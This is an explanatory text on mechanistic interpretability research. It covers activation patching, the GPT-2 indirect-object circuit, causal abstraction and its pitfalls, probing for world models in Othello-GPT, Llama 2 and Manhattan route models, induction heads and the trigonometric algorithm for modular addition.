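Suppose the logit for "Paris" minus the logit for "Rome" is 3.0 in the clean run, which makes Paris about 20 times as probable as Rome. In the corrupted run the difference is −1.0, and patching one head raises it to 2.0. The score is (2.0 + 1.0) / (3.0 + 1.0) = 0.75, so the patch closed three quarters of the gap between the two runs. A score of 0 means the patch left the logit difference at its corrupted value, and 1 means it fully restored the clean value.

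Logit differences suit transformers because each component adds its contribution to the residual stream. Probabilities distort these contributions, because adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by one percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. But logit differences can also mislead, because a patch that breaks the model lowers the score of the wrong answer, which looks like a partial recovery.

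The direction of copying also matters. Copying a clean activation into the corrupted run tests whether a component is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while copying a corrupted activation into the clean run tests whether the component is necessary for it. If either of two heads can do a job alone, corrupting one has no effect on the behaviour, but restoring either one recovers it. If the job needs both heads, corrupting either one stops the behaviour, and restoring only one doesn't recover it. Patching in only one direction can therefore miss part of a mechanism.

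Results also depend on how researchers corrupt the prompt. In 2022, Kevin Meng and colleagues added random noise to the vectors for a sentence's subject and concluded that GPT-2 XL recalls facts mainly in its early-middle feed-forward layers. When Zhang and Nanda instead replaced the subject with another real subject, the clear peak around layer 16 almost disappeared. Noise produced peaks two to five times as high. They suspect that noise puts the model into states that never occur with ordinary text, although they don't claim that results from noise are illusions.

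### A circuit for choosing the right name

The best-known attempt to trace a whole behaviour with these tools is *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022). It studied how GPT-2 small, a model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads that OpenAI released in 2019, continues an opening like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The answer is "Mary", the indirect object of "gave", so the paper calls the task indirect object identification. On test sentences built from 15 templates with random names, GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher score, or logit, than the wrong one 99.3% of the time, and the difference averaged 3.56.

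The corrupted sentences used three unrelated names, so no name appeared twice. To find which heads affect one another directly, the researchers patched only the path from one head to a chosen target, leaving the routes through other heads unchanged. They worked backwards from the output and found a circuit of 26 heads of seven kinds.

| Kind of head | Role in the example |
|---|---|
| Previous token | Records at "went" that the word before it was "John" |
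| Duplicate token | At the second "John", attends to the first and signals a repeat |
| Induction | Signals the same repeat by attending to "went" |
| S-inhibition | At the final "to", reads the signal and steers the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover | At the final "to", attends to "Mary" and raises her logit |
| Negative name mover | Lowers the logit of the name it attends to |
| Backup name mover | Copies the name when researchers ablate the name movers |

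The S in "S-inhibition" stands for the subject, John. Together, these heads find the names, discard the repeated one and output the one that remains.

Wang and colleagues tested several of these roles separately. The name movers' attention weight on the right name averaged 0.59. To test whether these heads copy names in general, the researchers fed names through each head's parameters and checked whether the same name came out among the top five predictions. It did more than 95% of the time for the name movers and less than 20% for an average head. The heads that detect the repeat mainly pass on the position of the repeated name. Replacing their output with output from sentences that had the first "John" in another position did at least 88% as much damage as patching the S-inhibition heads. Changing the name but keeping its position did less than 8% as much.

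To measure faithfulness, Wang and colleagues kept the circuit and replaced the output of every head outside it with that head's average over the three-name sentences. The logit difference fell by 0.46, so the circuit achieved 87% of the full model's performance. They used the three-name sentences because every sentence in the original set repeats a name. Averaging over the original set would have preserved information about the repetition and given the circuit part of the answer.

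They also checked completeness, because a faithful circuit can leave out parts that the model uses. If a circuit is complete, removing the same heads from it and from the full model should make both worse by similar amounts. This held when they removed a random set of heads or all the heads of one kind. But when they searched for the worst cases, they found sets of heads for which the two differed by up to 3.09, almost the entire effect. Judged by faithfulness alone, a smaller circuit without the backup and negative heads would have looked better than the published one, because it came closer to the full model's logit difference, within 0.1, despite being less complete.

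The most persuasive check tested whether repeating "Mary", the correct answer, would confuse the model, as it should if the model finds the answer by discarding repeated names. Inserting the sentence "Mary had a good day" raised the share of cases where the model preferred the wrong name from 0.7% to 23.4%. With an extra mention of "John" instead, the figure was 0.4%. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that someone could have found such sentences without knowing the circuit. They also couldn't fully explain the errors, because the S-inhibition heads now attended to the second "Mary" as well.

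### What re-examinations found missing

The circuit consists only of attention heads, and the feed-forward layers kept running throughout the tests. The model could still do the task when Wang and colleagues removed almost any single feed-forward layer, but it failed when they removed all the feed-forward layers after the first. They didn't work out what these layers contribute.

Zhang and Nanda tried to find the circuit again with ordinary patching, one head at a time. By swapping names and measuring logit differences, they detected three of the four S-inhibition heads but only one of the three name movers. Every head they detected was already in the published circuit, which supports the original result. But they concluded that a full account also needs the more precise method of path patching and a lot of manual inspection, which makes the analysis hard to repeat on a new task.

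A faithfulness score like 87% is less reliable than it looks. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, found that such scores are highly sensitive to seemingly insignificant changes in how researchers ablate the rest of the model. For example, a circuit has an easier task if the rest of the model still carries the information that some name is repeated than if the circuit must detect the repetition itself. On this view, a faithfulness score describes a circuit together with a particular ablation method.

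Researchers still use the task as a test bed. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports that GPT-2 small completed 79.7% of the paper's prompts correctly. That isn't directly comparable with the 99.3% of Wang and colleagues, who only compared the scores of the two names. The circuit explains an average preference for one name over the other, but the model's output also depends on other things.

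### Components that compensate for damage

Wang and colleagues discovered the backup heads when they ablated all three name movers. They expected the circuit to fail, but the logit difference fell by only 5%.

They guessed that dropout was the cause, since a model whose parts randomly switch off during training might learn to have spares. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) undermines this guess because it found similar compensation between attention layers in models trained without dropout. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) found it across several model families and sizes, on the full range of training text instead of one narrow task. The repair was imperfect and varied greatly between prompts, sometimes exceeding the original effect.

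Rushing and Nanda attribute some of this repair to the rescaling in layer normalisation rather than to a backup component. Removing a head can shorten the final vector, and the rescaling then magnifies what remains. Another part of the repair comes from small sets of neurons.

Heimersheim and Nanda reply that compensation usually weakens the evidence without destroying it. They cite an estimate that backups restore about 0.7 of a lost contribution. A head that normally adds 2.0 to the logit difference would then appear to add 0.6, which is still detectable. Patching can also avoid the problem by measuring a head's direct effect on the output, before other heads can compensate. Wang and colleagues found the name movers this way. The reply is weaker for studies that conclude a component is irrelevant because they see no change after ablating it.

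### When a network implements an algorithm

The circuit came with an algorithm in plain English, and causal abstraction formally defines what it means for a network to implement one. Roughly, changing a step of the algorithm should have the same effect as making the corresponding change inside the network.

Suppose the algorithm for the name task has one intermediate variable, which records whether the giver is the first or second person mentioned. In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", its value is "second", so the algorithm outputs the first name, "Mary". In "When Anna and Paul went to the park, Anna gave a ball to", its value is "first". If a researcher replaces "second" with this value while the algorithm runs on the Mary-and-John sentence, it outputs "John".

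She then does the same in the network. She replaces the part of the activation that is supposed to hold the variable with the same part from the Anna-and-Paul run and lets the network finish. If it outputs "John", the network and the algorithm agree. The proportion of swaps on which they agree is the interchange-intervention accuracy. A perfect score would mean that the algorithm correctly predicts the network's response to every swap. In practice, as *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) notes, researchers aim for approximate agreement.

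The variable may be spread over many neurons, so researchers need an alignment map, which converts the activation into new coordinates and assigns some of them to the variable. Distributed alignment search learns a rotation for this purpose by training it to make the swaps succeed. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, argue that the framework covers most of the field's methods, including patching, circuit analysis, concept erasure and steering (pushing activations in a chosen direction to change the output). If so, any weakness in the framework also affects those methods.

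### Several explanations for the same network

One such weakness is that more than one explanation may fit perfectly. Suppose a network outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. It could check whether at least one input is 1 and whether both are, then output 1 if the first check passes and the second fails. Or it could check whether only the first input is 1 and whether only the second is, then output 1 if either check passes. The two algorithms give the same outputs but have different intermediate steps, so interventions ought to distinguish them.

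*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) found that the field's usual criteria often don't single out one explanation. Several circuits could reproduce the same behaviour, and one circuit could have several interpretations. Several algorithms passed the causal alignment test on the same network, and a single algorithm could align with different parts of the activation space. Researchers call such explanations non-identifiable.

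Some of these cases are less troubling than they sound. If a network has two redundant routes to an answer, two circuits are each sufficient, and a complete account should include both. The completeness test of Wang and colleagues is meant to enforce this. Incompatible algorithms for the same network are a more serious problem, because they could lead to different predictions of its behaviour on new inputs.

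*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) accepts simplicity as a criterion for choosing between explanations, but points out that many incompatible circuits can remain even after researchers select for both faithfulness and small size. It recommends using more varied interventions when a network has redundant routes, and limiting how complicated an explanation may be when too many fit the data. If several explanations still fit, researchers should report all of them.

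### Maps that can match anything

The choice of alignment map creates a further problem. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that if researchers place no limits on the map, they can match any algorithm for a task perfectly to any network that solves the task. The proof rests on fairly mild assumptions, mainly that different inputs produce different activations at every layer and that, for each possible answer, every layer has some activation that leads to it.

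Under these assumptions, an activation contains all the information in the input. A powerful enough map can therefore recover the input, compute whatever variable the algorithm requires and choose an activation that produces the required answer. The map's computation is then wrongly attributed to the network. Pimentel and colleagues had similarly argued that a powerful enough probe can extract anything the sentence determines.

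The experiments went further than the theorem. Sutter and colleagues used the name task on Pythia, a family of openly available language models, testing models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. With a flexible non-linear map, they reached 100% interchange-intervention accuracy on models with random parameters, which can't do the task. They also matched the algorithm to the two smallest trained models, which had never learned it.

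Restricting the map to linear functions prevents this result. As the 410-million-parameter model trained, the accuracy of linear maps rose roughly in step with the model's ability to do the task. The most flexible map was near perfect from the start, so flexible maps may find a mechanism that the model doesn't have. But the restriction is only justified if the model stores the variable linearly. Some features, such as the days of the week, don't lie along a single direction, so linear maps may miss a real mechanism. Even the linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model did on the task, which suggests that the maps had learned part of the task.

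The most useful reply may be to test the map on new material. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, their flexible map failed. Their theorem shows that a perfect map exists, but not that anyone could learn one from limited data and have it work on unseen inputs. They still found maps that generalised to new sentences with familiar names, so the test needs to be demanding. They recommend deciding case by case how much flexibility to allow.

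### Random networks as a control

A more general safeguard is to run the same analysis on a network that can't contain the claimed mechanism. In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. The scientists had deliberately tested many locations without correcting for the number of tests. At a threshold of p < 0.05, a thousand tests where no effect exists will produce about 50 false positives.

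*The Dead Salmons* describes a similar experiment with BERT, using a copy with random parameters and 300 sentences from film reviews. Some of the activations correlated with whether a review was positive, and a probe predicted this with some success. Correcting for the number of tests removes the weak correlations, but it can't remove the result when a probe does much better than chance on a random network. Researchers have found similar artefacts in circuit discovery, causal abstraction and sparse autoencoders.

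The proposed remedy is a statistical test in which researchers apply their method to the trained network and to, say, 20 copies with random parameters. If the trained network scores higher than all 20, the p-value is 1/21, just under 0.05. Researchers can also use controls that take less compute, such as randomising a single block, rotating the activations at one layer or shuffling the labels. For probes, the comparison with random networks removed some false discoveries and made the remaining effects much smaller.

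*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* rightly calls beating random networks a low bar. Doing so shows that training produced something the method responds to, but not that the proposed algorithm is the right one, because a rival algorithm might beat the random networks by just as much. The position paper therefore asks researchers to state which questions their explanation is supposed to answer, how uncertain it is and which alternatives they have ruled out.

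Some researchers would blame these failures on particular methods and expect better methods to fix them. The paper argues that many of the fixes so far, such as random baselines and limits on the size of probes, are themselves statistical controls that researchers introduced one method at a time. Those who believe that a network really does implement one particular algorithm, whatever the tests can distinguish, still need evidence that singles it out, even if they are right. Engineers who only care whether a tool works also need a baseline, since a tool can look useful by luck. The paper exempts exploratory work, so a researcher who patches every head in a model to get ideas doesn't need a null model until she claims to have found something.

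## World models inside language models

The best-known claim to come out of probing is that a system trained only to predict text builds a world model, an internal representation of the state and rules of the situation a text describes. Proponents think that learning to predict text well leads to such a model. If a story has Anna put her keys in a drawer, empty the drawer into a box and carry the box to the attic, a system that tracks the keys can predict where she will find them, however unusual the wording. Sceptics think a language model stores a huge number of correlations between words without forming a coherent model of what the words describe. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller were among those who doubted in 2020 that text alone could teach a system that much.

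### Learning Othello from lists of moves

This is hard to check on ordinary text, because nobody can write down the full state of the world behind a newspaper article. *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) used the board game Othello, where the board is the whole world. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board. Each move must trap at least one opposing disc in a line between two of the player's own. The trapped discs change colour, so a square can change colour many times during a game.

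Li and colleagues trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, on games written as lists of squares, such as "C5, D6". They did not give it the board, the rules or the colours of the discs. One copy learned from 20 million games of random legal moves and another from about 110,000 championship games. On new games, the first copy's top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time and the second copy's 5.17%, compared with 93.29% for an untrained network. To rule out memorisation, they removed every game that began with C5, one of the four possible openings, and trained a new copy on 20 million of the remaining games. Its error rate was 0.02%.

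They then trained probes to predict whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong on at least 20% of squares, not much better than the roughly 27% on a network with random parameters. Probes with one hidden layer did far better, with an error of 1.7% at the seventh layer. Their error on the random network was about 26%, so they were not just computing the board on their own.

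To test whether the network used this information, the researchers adjusted its activations in small steps until the probe's output showed a board with one square changed, for example from white to black. They then took as many of the network's top predictions as the altered board had legal moves, and counted the illegal moves included and the legal moves missed. The adjustment reduced the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12. It worked just as well on 1,000 boards that no legal game can reach, reducing errors from 2.59 to 0.06. Memorised games could not explain this result.

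### What a change of labels revealed

Li and colleagues concluded that the representation of the board was "nonlinear in an essential way". Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) showed that it was linear in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*. They used the same network and a linear probe, but labelled each disc "mine" or "yours", from the point of view of the player whose turn it was, instead of "black" or "white". The linear probe's accuracy rose from about 75% to 99.6%, higher than that of the nonlinear probe with the old labels.

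Some arithmetic shows why the old labels failed. Suppose one direction in the activation has the value +1 when a disc belongs to the current player and −1 when it belongs to the opponent, and another has +1 on Black's turns and −1 on White's. The disc's colour is then the product of the two values, +1 for black and −1 for white. A linear probe can't compute a product, but a probe with a hidden layer can. The old score of 75% is also about what a probe would get if it recognised every empty square, roughly half the board on average, and guessed the colours of the discs at random.

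The new labels made interventions simpler too. Nanda and colleagues could flip a disc by adding the "mine" direction for its square to the residual stream at each layer. The average error was 0.10, against 2.72 without intervention. They could also erase a disc by adding the "empty" direction, with an error of 0.02.

The probe had failed because of its labels, but the failure was taken as a fact about the network. Nanda and colleagues warn against "projecting our preconceptions" onto a model, and point out that the choice of label can be hard to settle even in principle. Suppose a model of physics contains a neuron whose value is the square of the distance between two objects. Someone looking for distance would call this a non-linear representation, while someone looking for squared distance, which appears in Newton's law of gravitation, would call it linear.

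The mistake had not shown up in the intervention results either, because the edits based on black and white worked almost as well as the later ones (0.12 errors compared with 0.10). Both sets of labels describe the same board, so the case for "mine" and "yours" rests on simplicity and on other evidence about how the network works. For instance, some attention heads attend only to the current player's moves and others only to the opponent's.

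Even with the right labels, the internal board doesn't explain everything the network does. Nanda and colleagues found that from about move 30, the network often identified the legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where the probe could read the whole board correctly. Late in a game, when most of the empty squares are legal moves, a simpler rule may be enough. But editing the internal board late in the game still changed the predictions as expected, with an average of 0.11 errors against a baseline of 1.99, so the network probably has more than one way to find legal moves.

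Later work has tried to confirm the result in other models. Yuan and Søgaard trained seven kinds of language model on Othello, including 7-billion-parameter versions of Mistral and Qwen2.5 (*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, 2025). When trained on all of the random games, every model predicted illegal moves less than 0.1% of the time. The error rate rose to between 3 and 6% when the models had to produce two moves in a row. Training a model on English first usually made it worse at Othello.

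Yuan and Søgaard learned a linear map from one model's activations to another's and measured how closely the two then matched, rather than probing for the board. The similarity ranged from 69% to 97%. This seems to be weaker evidence of a world model than the earlier probes, although they regard it as more direct. Two models can resemble each other without either representing the board, for example because the activations of both change with the number of moves played. The models compared were also trained on only 20,000 games, and those trained on random games still predicted illegal moves 24% to 38% of the time.

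### Maps and dates in Llama 2

In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) looked for a map of the world in models trained on ordinary text rather than Othello games, mainly Meta's Llama 2 family, with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They ran the names of places, people, works and news stories through each model and trained linear probes to predict coordinates or dates from the activation at the last token. The table gives the results for the largest model. R² is the share of the variation that the probe accounts for on names it was not trained on, where 1 means perfect predictions and 0 means predictions no better than always guessing the average.

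| Names | Number | Probe predicts | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places worldwide | 39,585 | Latitude and longitude | 0.911 |
| Places in the United States | 29,997 | Latitude and longitude | 0.864 |
| Places in New York City | 19,838 | Latitude and longitude | 0.359 |
| Historical figures | 37,539 | Year of death | 0.835 |
| Songs, films and books | 31,321 | Release date | 0.885 |
| *New York Times* headlines | 28,389 | Publication date | 0.746 |

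Probes with a hidden layer did little better (0.926 for places worldwide). Larger models gave higher scores, and the smaller Pythia models did much worse than Llama 2, perhaps because they were trained on 300 billion tokens of text instead of 2 trillion.

But a probe can produce a map that isn't in the model. Suppose the activation for "Lyon" only records that the place is in France. A probe trained on many French places can learn to add France's average latitude whenever that feature is present, which would place most towns roughly right. To check for this, Gurnee and Tegmark trained the probe without any places from one country, then tested it on that country. Their error measure was the share of places that the probe put closer to the target's true position than it put the target itself, which would be 0.5 for random guesses. For the 70-billion-parameter model, leaving out the country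 raised this error from 0.071 to 0.164. The probe tended to put the missing country in the right direction relative to others but at the wrong distance.

In New York, leaving out a borough raised the error from 0.262 to 0.433, not far from chance. Leaving out a century of historical figures raised the error for dates only from 0.115 to 0.119. Gurnee and Tegmark call the geographical result weak evidence that the model has learned the features itself, but acknowledge that a hierarchy of membership features, such as regions that cross borders, could still explain it.

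Some single neurons also respond to location or date. Fixing the value of one such neuron in the 7-billion-parameter model changed the decade the model predicted for a famous song, a film and a book. Switching off one of the location neurons worsened predictions most in sentences about climate zones. So the model makes some use of this information, though these experiments tested only a handful of neurons, not the whole map.

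Another objection is that the map may already be in the text. Towns that lie close together tend to appear in the same sentences, and researchers had shown by 2009 that simple counts of which names appear together can approximately recover the relative positions of cities. One study did the same for Middle-earth, using the text of *The Lord of the Rings*. Finding a map in Llama 2 therefore doesn't show that the model did more than record which names occur together. Gurnee and Tegmark reply that the earlier studies covered only a few hundred well-known cities and found fairly weak correlations. Fitting the same probe to word statistics for the same 39,585 places would be a better answer.

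If a network has turned billions of co-occurrences into something close to latitude and longitude, it has still organised the statistics into a representation of the world, even if they were its only source. The objection instead undermines the idea that a model must contain either statistics or a map, but not both. A harder problem is that a map of coordinates has no rules and doesn't change as a story unfolds. Gurnee and Tegmark accept this and describe their findings as basic ingredients of a world model.

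### Good directions from a bad map

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, tested a case where the rules are known. They built a graph of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets, then wrote routes between the start and end points of real taxi rides as lists of directions, such as "north, east, east". They trained transformers from scratch on three kinds of route: shortest paths, shortest paths with random variation to imitate traffic, and random walks.

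The models appeared to perform very well. Between 96 and 99% of their routes were valid, and the model trained on shortest paths produced the shortest possible route 97% of the time. Linear probes on the last layer identified the current intersection more than 90% of the time.

Vafa and colleagues argue that a model can earn such scores and still have serious faults. They define a model as having recovered a world if, after any sequence of steps, it allows exactly the continuations that the world allows. A model that never errs on the next step meets this definition, but one that errs only rarely can fall far short of it. They give the example of Connect Four played on a board 1,000 rows high until every column is full. A program that ignores the board and picks one of the seven columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because columns are hardly ever full.

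They therefore tested longer continuations in two ways. In the compression test, they took two routes that reached the same intersection and had the same destination, and checked whether the model allowed the same continuations after both. In the distinction test, they took two different states and looked at the continuations that are legal from only one of them. They measured how many of these the model correctly treated as legal from that state and illegal from the other. They ran the same tests on Othello-GPT.

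| Training data | Top prediction is legal | Probe finds the state | Compression | Distinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan, shortest paths | 100% | 91% | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Manhattan, shortest paths with variation | 100% | 92% | 0.05 | 0.24 |
| Manhattan, random walks | 100% | 99% | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Othello, championship games | 94.8% | 90.6% | 0.00 | 0.27 |
| Othello, random games | 99.99% | 98.3% | 0.98 | 1.00 |

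(The figures for legal moves and probes on Othello come from Li and colleagues, and the 100% figures are rounded.)

Vafa and colleagues also drew the street map implied by the routes of the model trained on random walks. The model treated some streets as running north-west when they ran east, and other streets on the map would need flyovers. To test whether the model had the right map and only made occasional mistakes, they added errors to correct routes at the rate the model made them. The map drawn from those routes was much closer to the real one.

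The compression test is strict. It draws 30 continuations after the first route and fails the model if any turn in them has a probability below 1% after the second route, so a drop from 1.1% to 0.9% is enough to fail. The distinction test puts the shortest-path models at a disadvantage, because their training gave them no reason to allow legal but pointless turns. Low scores on these two tests alone would therefore be weak evidence that a model's map is faulty.

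The models' failures on detours are harder to explain away. While a model was giving directions, Vafa and colleagues sometimes replaced its chosen turn with the legal turn to which it gave the lowest probability. They always left a valid way to the destination, which a driver with a street map would have found. For the model trained on shortest paths, the share of valid routes fell from 99% to 66% when they replaced 1% of its turns, and to 6% when they replaced 10%. The model trained on random walks was much more robust and still produced valid routes 97% of the time when they replaced half of its turns with random legal ones.

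The two copies of Othello-GPT differed in the same way. Expert players avoid most legal moves, so championship games cover a narrower range of positions than random games do. Replacing some of its moves with random ones hardly affected the copy trained on random games, but the championship copy completed only 5% of its games legally when a tenth of its moves were replaced. Whether prediction produces a coherent world model seems to depend heavily on how much of the world the training data covers. Chatbots learn from human writing, which is also a selective record, so the success with random games is a less reliable guide to them than it first appears.

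### From Kepler to Newton

A world model should also help with new problems. In the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which let him predict their paths but not explain them. Isaac Newton's law of gravitation explained the ellipses and much else. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a transformer that predicts orbits has made the same step from prediction to explanation.

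Researchers simulated planets moving around suns under Newton's laws, recorded their coordinates at regular intervals, and trained a transformer to predict the next positions. It predicted orbits accurately, even in solar systems it had not seen. They then fine-tuned the model, continuing its training on a small new dataset, to predict the gravitational force on a planet. If the model had learned something like Newton's mechanics, a few examples should have been enough for it to predict the force correctly in other cases.

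The model's force predictions were poor. Vafa and colleagues used symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits a set of numbers, to find the law the predictions followed. The resulting formula looked nothing like Newton's law of gravity, in which the force is proportional to the product of the two masses and falls with the square of the distance. The formula also changed with the sample of solar systems. The model seems to have learned separate rules of thumb for different cases, and studies of how networks do arithmetic have found the same pattern.

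The new dataset might have been too small for any learner. The paper's general test, called an inductive bias probe, therefore includes an ideal learner that receives the same small datasets and the true state (for orbits, the planets' relative positions, velocities and masses). A model with the right world model should extend the examples to new cases as this learner does, but the transformer's extrapolations had little in common with its extrapolations.

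They applied the test to Othello by giving each board a random label of 0 or 1 and fine-tuning a model on a few labelled games. They then checked whether the model gave the same label to two sequences of moves that lead to the same board. The models' predictions depended more on which next moves were legal than on the board itself, so they tended to treat different boards alike if those boards allowed the same moves. The network could still represent a board that a probe can read and an intervention can alter, because it needs the board to work out the legal moves, and a little extra training may mostly reuse what its last layers already compute.

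### Which results deserve the name

Much of the disagreement over world models comes from differing definitions. Li and colleagues define a world model as an understandable model of the process that produces the sequences, and their evidence was a state that could be read with a probe and changed by editing. Othello-GPT trained on random games meets this definition and the stricter one from the New York study. Llama 2's map of places meets a weaker definition, an organised representation of facts about the world. The taxi models contain the current intersection in readable form but don't use it consistently. The orbit model predicts well, but fine-tuning revealed no general law behind its predictions.

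The appropriate definition of a world model depends on what someone wants to do with the model. For monitoring whether a model represents some fact, a readable state that affects its output may be enough. Scientists who hope to learn a new law of nature from a network trained on measurements need the most demanding definition, and the orbit study suggests that a network can predict accurately without meeting it.

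For large language models, the closest thing to the stricter test is a set of seating puzzles in the New York study. Vafa and colleagues gave eight models, including GPT-4 and Llama 3, statements about where three people were sitting. They then checked whether a model judged further statements the same way after either of two different sets of statements that left the same arrangements possible. The models passed this compression test in 8% to 53% of cases. They reasoned step by step before each answer, so a careless slip in one answer could look like an incoherent model of the seats. The models date from 2022 to 2024, and newer ones may well be more consistent, but solving the puzzles wouldn't prove that they are. GPT-4 solved every fully specified puzzle but passed the compression test in only 21% of cases.

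## Algorithms recovered from trained networks

Researchers can read and edit Othello-GPT's internal representation of the board, but those experiments didn't show how the network gets from the board to a legal move. That procedure is an algorithm, the middle of Marr's three levels, and researchers have recovered algorithms in only a few cases. The most complete account comes from a tiny network trained on a single task. Two research groups have studied arithmetic in some of the same language models and given accounts that seem to contradict each other.

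### Induction heads

The opening of *Harry Potter* mentions "Mrs Dursley" several times, so when a model reaches "Mrs" again, "Dursley" is a good guess for the next word. Two attention heads in different layers can produce this guess together (treating each word as one token, for simplicity).

1. At every position, a head in an earlier layer attends to the token just before and copies its identity forward. The activation at the first "Dursley" now contains the information that the previous word was "Mrs".
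2. At the later "Mrs", a head in a higher layer, the induction head, has a query that matches keys saying "the previous word was Mrs". It therefore attends to the first "Dursley", copies that word and raises its logit.

Induction heads follow a rule that works for any pair of words, so they don't depend on memorised common phrases. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) identifies them by running a model on repeated sequences of random tokens, where phrases memorised in training don't help. A head qualifies if it attends to the token that came after the previous occurrence of the current token, and makes the model more likely to predict that token next.

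They also proposed a much broader hypothesis, that induction heads are behind most in-context learning. In-context learning is a model's ability to use earlier text, including examples in the prompt, to predict what follows. They measured it by how much lower the model's loss was at the 500th token of a text than at the 50th, where the loss is −ln p and p is the probability the model gave to the correct token. In models with more than one layer, this gap grew from under 0.15 to about 0.4 in a short period, after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training, and then stayed there. A gap of 0.4 means the model typically gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50.

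Induction heads formed in the same period. On the *Harry Potter* passage, the models became better at completing the repeated name "Dursleys" and worse at predicting the first mention of "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" up to that point in the text.

The timing could still be a coincidence. For example, the networks might have been learning to combine layers in general, which would help with many things at once. To test whether induction heads were responsible, Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture. A one-layer model normally can't form induction heads, because their two steps need separate layers. They let each head mix the previous token's key into the current token's key, which makes one layer enough. One-layer models then developed the in-context learning they had lacked, and deeper models developed it earlier. In small models without feed-forward layers, removing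 the induction heads eliminated almost all in-context learning.

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" reports no ablations for its largest models and only about 15 snapshots from their training, and it describes that evidence as correlational. The constant gap of 0.4 nats between the loss at the 50th token and the loss at the 500th might also hide changes in how the models use context. Predictions at the 50th token improve during training too, so a model may need new mechanisms to keep the gap the same.

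Later work supports an important but not exclusive role for induction heads. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports the effect of removing them from three models that had to learn patterns in made-up sequences. The models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance, while the 3-billion-parameter model became much worse but stayed above chance. Removing the same number of other heads did little damage. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) treats induction heads and function-vector heads as distinct but correlated mechanisms. The output of a function-vector head represents the task that a prompt's examples illustrate, such as translating into French.

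The training data also affects when induction heads form. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) found that longer contexts delay them. Natural text may partly offset this delay because repeated words tend to appear close together.

### Adding numbers on a circle

The fullest account of a learned algorithm is of modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. With a modulus of 113, the sum starts again at 0 when it reaches 113, so 55 + 71 = 126 becomes 13. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) explains how a one-layer transformer trained on this task finds the answers.

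The network represents a number a as a point on a circle, at the angle wa, by storing cos(wa) and sin(wa). Here w = 2πk/113, where k is a whole number called the frequency. Adding two numbers then means adding two angles, and starting again at 0 takes care of itself, because 113 steps bring the point back to where it began. To add the angles, the network combines the stored values according to two identities from school trigonometry:

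cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb)

sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)·cos(wb) + cos(wa)·sin(wb)

It then gives each candidate answer c a score:

cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b))·cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))·sin(wc)

A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 only when the angle is a whole number of turns. Because 113 is prime, this happens only when a + b − c is a multiple of 113, which makes c the right answer. The score is also easy for a transformer to compute, because it is the dot product of a pair of numbers that depends on the sum and a fixed pair for each candidate. Transformers already use dot products to score possible next tokens.

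A modulus of 7 is small enough to check by hand. The sum 5 + 4 = 9 becomes 2. With k = 1, each step is a seventh of a turn, or 51.4 degrees. The number 5 is at 257.1 degrees, with cosine −0.22 and sine −0.97, and 4 is at 205.7 degrees, with cosine −0.90 and sine −0.43. The identities give

cosine of the sum = (−0.22)(−0.90) − (−0.97)(−0.43) = −0.22

sine of the sum = (−0.97)(−0.90) + (−0.22)(−0.43) = 0.97

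This is the point at 102.9 degrees, where the number 2 belongs. The scores for all seven candidates are:

| Candidate answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1 | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| k = 2 | −0.90 | −0.22 | 1.00 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Sum | −1.12 | 0.40 | 2.00 | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 | −0.28 |

The right answer scores highest with just one frequency, but adding a second increases its lead over the runner-up from 0.38 to 1.60. The extra frequencies matter much more with 113 numbers, because with any single frequency some wrong answer scores 0.998, almost the same as the right answer's 1. The network used five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). If they all had equal weight, the right answer would score 5 and the numbers next to it about −2.

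Nanda and colleagues tested this explanation by replacing or removing parts of the network. Replacing the network's scores with the formula improved the loss from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸. Removing any of the five frequencies from the scores raised the loss considerably, while removing everything else lowered it by 70%. Removing the ten directions in the feed-forward output that carry the sines and cosines for the five frequencies raised the loss to 5.27, which is worse than giving every answer the same probability (4.73).

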